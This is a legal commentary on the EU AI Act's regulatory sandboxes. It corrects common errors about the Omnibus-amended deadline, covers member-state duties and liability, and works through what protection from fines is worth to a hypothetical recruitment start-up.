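Most wrong dates for the sandbox deadline come from pages that were accurate when written. Mistakes about what a sandbox does are harder to correct because some sandboxes in other fields do offer exemptions from the law.

### "The deadline is 2 August 2026"

The August 2026 deadline was correct until 27 July 2026. *Article 57 AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, part of the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online guide to the Act, still gave the old date on 5 August. The Future of Life Institute's overview of national sandboxes still gave it on 1 September, although the institute's website also publishes the full text of the amending law. The overview dates from May 2025, when that deadline was correct, but the institute calls it a work in progress and promises updates, so a reader could easily take the date as current.

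Journal articles have the same problem, and nobody is likely to update them. Ahern's article, published in December 2025, gives the 2026 deadline. The law has since changed, so the article is no longer a correct source for the date.

The Omnibus added paragraph 3a, on the AI Office's sandbox, to Article 57 when it changed the deadline. A copy that goes straight from paragraph 3 to paragraph 4, as Mishcon de Reya's did, is therefore the old version, with the old deadline.

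### "The deadline is 2 December 2027"

The Council wanted this date in March 2026. An article from that spring could correctly report it as the governments' position, but it never became law for sandboxes. It is easy to mistake for the sandbox deadline because the high-risk requirements for Annex III systems begin that day. A government that planned for it would open its sandbox four months late.

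### "The deadline moved by 16 months"

FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Omnibus Deal*, a blog post about what the May 2026 agreement means for Irish companies, gives the correct new deadline, 2 August 2027, but wrongly calls the change a 16-month delay. The original deadline was 2 August 2026, so the delay is 12 months. The post refers to the original deadline only as "an earlier date", so readers can't check the length of the delay.

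The 16-month figure probably comes from the Annex III requirements, which were delayed by that much. It could also come from the Council's position, which would have moved the sandbox deadline by 16 months, to December 2027. The error matters most to someone who adds 16 months to the original deadline and gets 2 December 2027.

### Summaries that leave the sandbox date out

*Digital Omnibus on AI: what changed in the EU AI Act*, a guide on an independent information website, claims to cover every change the Omnibus made. It lists 11 changes, none of which concerns sandboxes, so it omits both the new sandbox deadline and the AI Office's sandbox. The guide gives the high-risk dates correctly, but a reader who took the list as complete would wrongly conclude that the sandbox deadline had not changed.

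The omission is understandable because the sandbox deadline is in Article 57, while the general timetable for applying the Act is in Article 113. Anyone who compared only the old and new versions of Article 113 would miss it.

### "Every state must build its own sandbox"

A member state doesn't need a sandbox of its own and may instead share one with other states or join an existing one, as long as the coverage is equivalent. The Future of Life Institute's overview opens by saying that each member state must establish at least one sandbox at national level. It later adds that states may do this jointly, but doesn't mention joining an existing sandbox. The first sentence of Article 57(1), read alone, also suggests that each state needs its own.

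### "Companies must take part"

Article 57 obliges member states to offer a sandbox, and companies decide whether to apply. FoxxeLabs asks whether regulators will "require formal sandbox participation", but the article gives them no power to do so.

Ahern expects some companies to stay out of the sandboxes. Those with good lawyers and strong testing teams may see a sandbox as a slower way to do the same work. A provider that applies the EU's harmonised technical standards, once they exist, gets a presumption that its system meets the requirements they cover, which a sandbox can't offer. Companies can also ask the authorities questions without joining a sandbox.

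FoxxeLabs also exaggerates when it warns of a "testing vacuum" until August 2027. Article 60 lets companies test high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox, subject to its own safeguards. The Omnibus extended this option from Annex III systems to AI in many regulated products.

### "The EU sandbox replaces the national ones"

According to Recital 24 of the Omnibus, the AI Office's optional sandbox needs a clearly defined scope so that it doesn't overlap with the national ones. Even if the AI Office opened it, each of the 27 member states would still have to meet the sandbox requirement.

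### "A sandbox suspends the law"

The most serious mistake is to think that a sandbox waives legal requirements, because a company that believes this could break the law during a test. FoxxeLabs describes sandboxes as offering "regulatory oversight and flexibility" and wonders whether companies that test in-house might get "relief" as well. According to Ahern, the OECD, a more authoritative body, also understood in 2023 that an AI sandbox might waive legal provisions.

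The AI Act's sandboxes do not suspend regulators' powers. Article 57(11), as amended, still begins with the rule that sandboxes "shall not affect the supervisory or corrective powers" of the authorities supervising them. If an authority could order a company to correct its system outside the sandbox, it can do so inside. The recitals that Mishcon de Reya reproduces refer to "strict regulatory oversight" and list compliance with the Act and other laws as an aim of the testing.

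Some people in industry describe sandboxes the same way. Hidalgo (2026), director of AI at the Spanish digital business association Adigital, argues in *Qué es un 'sandbox', la infraestructura que Europa necesita* that sandboxes give companies better support in following the rules and don't relax them. A business association might have been expected to prefer exemptions.

The last sentence of Article 57(11) does benefit companies by requiring authorities to use their discretion "with the objective of supporting innovation", though only "within the limits of the relevant law". Ahern gives the example of a law that allows proportionate treatment of small companies. An authority might give the recruitment start-up three weeks to repair its records instead of stopping the test at once, but it couldn't excuse the start-up from keeping records that the law requires.

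### Liability for damage

Under Article 57(12), someone unlawfully denied a job because of recruitment software that a start-up was testing in a sandbox could still sue the start-up as if there were no sandbox. Where national law requires proof of carelessness, the start-up might point out that an authority had approved its sandbox plan, but Article 57 doesn't make that approval a defence.

Ahern thinks this may deter companies and suggests requiring participants to buy insurance that would compensate third parties. The UK took that approach for self-driving vehicles in 2018. Insurance would also help injured people, since a start-up with little money may be unable to pay damages. But the premium would be one more cost for the small companies that sandboxes are meant to attract.

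### Protection from fines

Short summaries of the protection from AI Act fines tend to omit some of its conditions. The Future of Life Institute's overview, for example, includes the condition that companies follow the authority's guidance, but not the condition that they keep to the sandbox plan and the terms of participation. A company that did everything the authority advised but tested on more people than the plan allowed could lose its protection.

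The protection covers only administrative fines. An authority can still find that the company broke the law, issue a warning or order it to change the system.

The sentence on liability covers "providers and prospective providers", but the sentence on fines mentions only prospective providers. If a company that already sells a system joins a sandbox to test a major new version, it would be sensible to treat it as a prospective provider of that version, but the text is open to other readings.

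A start-up's protection from fines under other laws depends largely on whether the authority responsible was "actively involved" in the supervision. A data protection authority that only received copies of the paperwork probably wouldn't count. A national equality body with the power to impose fines can still fine the start-up for discrimination if nobody invited it to take part.

### What the protection is worth to a small company

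Suppose the recruitment start-up earns €4 million a year from other software and enters a sandbox in early 2028, after the high-risk requirements for recruitment take effect. Under Article 99(4) of the AI Act, the maximum fine for breaching a provider's high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for SMEs.

The start-up's ceiling is €120,000, which is 3% of its €4 million turnover. Without the rule for SMEs, the ceiling would be €15 million, almost four times its turnover. A company's turnover must reach €500 million before 3% of it equals €15 million, so in practice the percentage is always the lower figure for an SME. The start-up would probably lose this advantage if a large group owned it, because the EU's definition of an SME takes the owner's size into account.

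*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), known as the Omnibus, extended the lower ceiling on fines to small mid-caps. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million now faces a maximum fine of €3 million under Article 99(4), down from €15 million.

Now suppose the start-up keeps to its plan, which allows tests in three shops with the rankings hidden from recruiters. The authority advises that the start-up's record-keeping is good enough, but another regulator later disagrees. The start-up must improve its records, but it can't be fined under the AI Act.

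If the start-up instead gives the software to a fourth shop, where recruiters use the rankings to reject people, it departs from the plan and loses its protection. It probably also puts the software into service without the required conformity assessment, which is an infringement in itself. The start-up can then be fined up to €120,000, though the fine for a first offence by a small company might be much lower.

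Breaching data protection law could cost the start-up far more. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher, with no lower cap for SMEs. Suppose that in both versions a court also decides that the start-up had no right to use 30 applicants' CVs and awards each applicant €1,000.

| | Keeps to the plan and guidance | Uses the software in a fourth shop |
|---|---|---|
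| Maximum AI Act fine | None | €120,000 |
| Maximum GDPR fine if the data protection authority took part and gave guidance | None | Probably €20 million |
| Maximum GDPR fine if that authority did not take part | €20 million | €20 million |
| Compensation to applicants | €30,000 | €30,000 |

The "probably" is there because Article 57(12) doesn't repeat the conditions about the plan and good faith when it deals with other laws. A company could argue that the data protection authority's involvement was enough. But the start-up would struggle to show that the authority had given guidance on using CVs from a shop that wasn't in the plan.

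A data protection authority is unlikely to fine such a small company anything close to €20 million. Even so, a small company that handles personal data may gain more from having that authority actively involved than from protection against AI Act fines.

### Before the high-risk requirements apply

The protection covers very little until the high-risk requirements begin. If the start-up entered a sandbox on 2 August 2027 and left four months later, it couldn't be fined for breaching those requirements anyway, because they wouldn't yet apply to recruitment software. They won't apply to AI in regulated products until August 2028.

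Some parts of the Act already apply, including the prohibitions and certain transparency duties. The maximum fine for a prohibited practice is €35 million or 7% of turnover, which for the start-up would mean €280,000. No authority should agree to a plan for something clearly illegal, but some cases are borderline. For example, the Act bans most uses of AI to infer people's emotions at work, and the start-up might want to analyse how confident applicants sound in video interviews. If the authority advised that this was lawful and another regulator later disagreed, the protection would be useful.

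### How far can authorities relax the rules?

Scholars disagree about how much freedom a sandbox should give companies, and the Act is unclear about how far its rules apply during testing. Many of a provider's duties concern systems on the market or in service, while a sandbox is for systems that are not yet either. Ahern finds it plausible that none of these duties apply inside a sandbox, but thinks the better view is that the relevant ones do. There would be no reason to protect participants from fines if nothing they did could infringe the Act.

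That argument is good but not conclusive, because the protection would still have a purpose for rules that apply regardless, such as the prohibitions. The Act is clearer about real-world testing, which doesn't count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service if the company meets the conditions. A company that tests on real job applicants may therefore have a clearer legal position than one that tests on old CVs in its office. Ahern wanted the Commission to remove the doubt by confirming that sandbox activities would not count as breaches of the Act.

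Other scholars want more generous treatment for participants. Lezgioğlu Özer, whom Ahern cites, thinks the limited protection from liability fails to balance the interests involved. Novelli and colleagues, whom Ahern also cites, favour a presumption of conformity for companies that complete a sandbox. Such a presumption would make sandboxes more attractive but also put more pressure on officials to approve systems they had spent months helping to improve.

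EU policy is also inconsistent about whether sandboxes should relax rules. Ahern cites a proposal for medicines that would allow temporary, adapted rules in a sandbox, and the Draghi report on European competitiveness, which recommended relaxing rules during tests of clean technologies. Ahern argues that sandboxes serve different purposes. Relaxing rules makes sense when a regulator is still working out what the rules should be, as in some energy projects, but the AI Act already has detailed rules, and its sandboxes help companies apply them.

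This distinction is useful but imperfect, because sandboxes under Article 57 are also expected to produce recommendations for revising the Act. An authority could learn more about whether a requirement is necessary by watching a company work without it. That is a reason to change the law, but it doesn't give an authority the power to ignore the law now.

The Act does contain one exception, in Article 59. It lets participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only to develop certain AI systems in the public interest. A hospital project might qualify, but software that ranks applicants for shop jobs almost certainly wouldn't. The data must be necessary for the project, and participants must keep it secure and delete it afterwards. Ahern reports a belief that the exception could be too burdensome to attract many companies.

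### The Council's recommendation of December 2026

The Council's statement on its recommendation for sandboxes in general is likely to add to the confusion, because it mentions "temporary exemptions or regulatory flexibility". The Brussels Times report doesn't mention the AI Act, but someone who had just heard that every state must open an AI sandbox could easily assume the two were connected.

The AI Act's sandbox requirement and the Commission's proposed recommendation on sandboxes differ in scope and legal force. Divissenko describes the proposal, published alongside the Commission's European Innovation Act, as non-binding. According to its description on Europalov, it was meant to create a common framework for sandboxes "in areas not yet covered by EU legislation". AI sandboxes already have their own rules in Articles 57 and 58 of the AI Act.

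The difference also affects liability. The recommendation leaves the conditions to the states, but Article 57(12) already settles the main question for AI sandboxes, so a state can't use the recommendation to release a company from paying for damage.

An exemption is valid only if a law allows it. A city could exempt a company testing delivery robots from a local parking rule if national law gave it that power. The Council's statement is a recommendation, which can't release anyone from an EU regulation, so a company that stopped keeping required records because of it would have no defence under the AI Act.
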